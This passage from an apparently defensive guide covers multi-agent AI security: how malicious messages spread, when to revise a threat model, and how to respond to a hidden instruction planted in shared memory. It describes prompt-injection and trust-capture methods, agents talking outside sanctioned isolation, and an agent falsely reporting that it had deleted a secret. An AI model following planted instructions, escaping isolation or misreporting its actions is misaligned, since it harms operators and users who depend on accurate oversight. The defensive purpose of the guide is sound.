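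Kavathekar and colleagues also planted an agent that relied only on persuasion, and it failed every time. This conflicts with the live exercises, where persuasion was enough on Microsoft's platform to spread a message through six agents and to start a campaign against a seventh participant's reputation. Perhaps persuasion works only on agents with a shared history and reputations to exploit, which a team assembled for one task doesn't have. Whatever the reason, an operator shouldn't drop an attack from its tests just because it failed in a laboratory.

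### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Suppose each agent that obeys a malicious message forwards it to k others, and each of those obeys with probability p. Every agent that obeys then leads kp more to obey, on average. If kp is below 1, the message stops spreading after about 1/(1 − kp) agents have obeyed it, counting the first. If kp is above 1, it can keep spreading until no new agents are left or somebody stops it.

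An agent that obeys malicious messages 5% of the time may look acceptable when tested alone. If it can forward a message to 10 others, kp is 0.5 and an outbreak reaches two agents on average. If the same agent can reach 30 others, kp is 1.5 and the number of new victims grows by about half in each round. A limit on forwarding could therefore contain an attack without making any agent more suspicious of messages, including those from helpful participants.

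The sum treats agents as independent, but real agents influence each other. In the trust-capture attack, an agent's caution led it to the attacker's other accounts. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents took their agreement as confirmation although both relied on the same doubtful account. The survey *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) therefore recommends analysing the paths by which trust and risk spread between agents, as well as each agent's strength.

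Tests of single agents are still worth running because they need few resources and can rule out a model that obeys strangers freely. They can't establish how agents will behave when they interact, or even whether they can interact. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, so it is an assumption for operators to test that participants cannot communicate.

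### When to revise the threat model

A test result applies to the network as it was on the day of the test. The staff should review the threat table after any of five kinds of change.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model behind one of the operator's agents | How the agent treats strangers' instructions | Every row in which that agent reads outside text |
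| A new permission | How much damage a hijacked agent can do | Every path that leads to the agent |
| A surge of accounts | The share of accounts that one attacker could hold | Voting, random review and limits on new accounts |
| A repair to a verifier | The validity of results accepted earlier | Those results, and a set of known bad ones |
| An incident | The ratings, or the belief that the table was complete | The same attack and close variations |

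A permission that looks minor when someone requests it can still help an attacker. If the summarising agent can open links in posts, an attacker can put instructions on a linked web page and change them after the moderator has read the page. The edited rule document in *Agents of Chaos* worked in much the same way.

The staff should decide in advance how many new accounts count as a surge. If 40 accounts normally register each week, chance alone would seldom produce more than 60, so 60 is a reasonable threshold. A surge may only mean that a popular site has mentioned the network, so the staff shouldn't treat the newcomers as attackers. But if a surge raised one attacker's share of the accounts from 10% to 30%, the chance of that attacker controlling both randomly chosen reviewers would rise from 1% to 9%.

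Outside participants can change models without announcing it, so some changes won't trigger a new test. The example network could therefore repeat a few planted attacks every three months.

### Responding to an incident

Suppose the research lead discovers on Thursday that an entry accepted into the example network's shared memory on Monday contains a hidden instruction. The staff have to suspend what is causing the harm, trace what depended on it, undo the damage, notify the people affected and amend the threat model.

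They should first suspend the entry and any credentials it could have exposed, then pause the morning digest, which might carry the instruction to everyone. Microsoft Research recommends quarantining suspected outbreaks and limiting how fast and how many times a message can pass between agents. The staff can also suspend the account that submitted the entry, but its owner may be an honest participant whose agent somebody hijacked. The notice should say that the suspension is temporary and give a date for a decision.

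Tracing depends on records the network made before the incident. Suppose the log shows that 60 agents read the entry and have since submitted 90 contributions, 14 of which cite it. The staff should recheck those 14 first, but they should then recheck the other 76 too, because a hijacked agent has no reason to cite the text that hijacked it. They also need to trace copies of the entry, including reworded ones. In Microsoft's invisibility test, the intermediary rewrote the attacker's request in its own words, so a search for the original text would have missed it. Only a record of which agents had contacted which others could have revealed the whole path.

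To roll back, the staff restore the version of the shared memory from before Monday's entry and add back later work that passes its tests again. This is slower than deleting everything since Monday, but it avoids discarding three days of other people's work. They should inspect the restored system directly rather than rely on an agent's account of it. An agent in *Agents of Chaos* reported that it had deleted a secret, but it had wiped its own email setup and left the message containing the secret in the online mailbox.

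The operator then has to tell the owners of all 60 agents, since it can't clean their computers itself. It should write to the owners directly, because a hijacked agent might not pass the warning on. The message should describe what to look for, such as unfamiliar instructions saved in the agent's memory since Monday. It shouldn't quote the malicious instruction in full, because many owners have an agent that reads their email and might follow the instruction.

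Finally, the staff record the cause and update the threat model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A team of three can't investigate every bad post this way, but it could ask an outsider to review the few incidents that caused lasting harm.

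Promising the change is not enough. After a colleague warned it about suspicious requests, an agent in *Agents of Chaos* announced a "lesson learned" and said it would stop complying, but Shapira et al. could find no lasting entry for this in its memory files. The example network's amended row should name the software that changed, the person responsible for it, and a planted copy of the attack for the staff to rerun.
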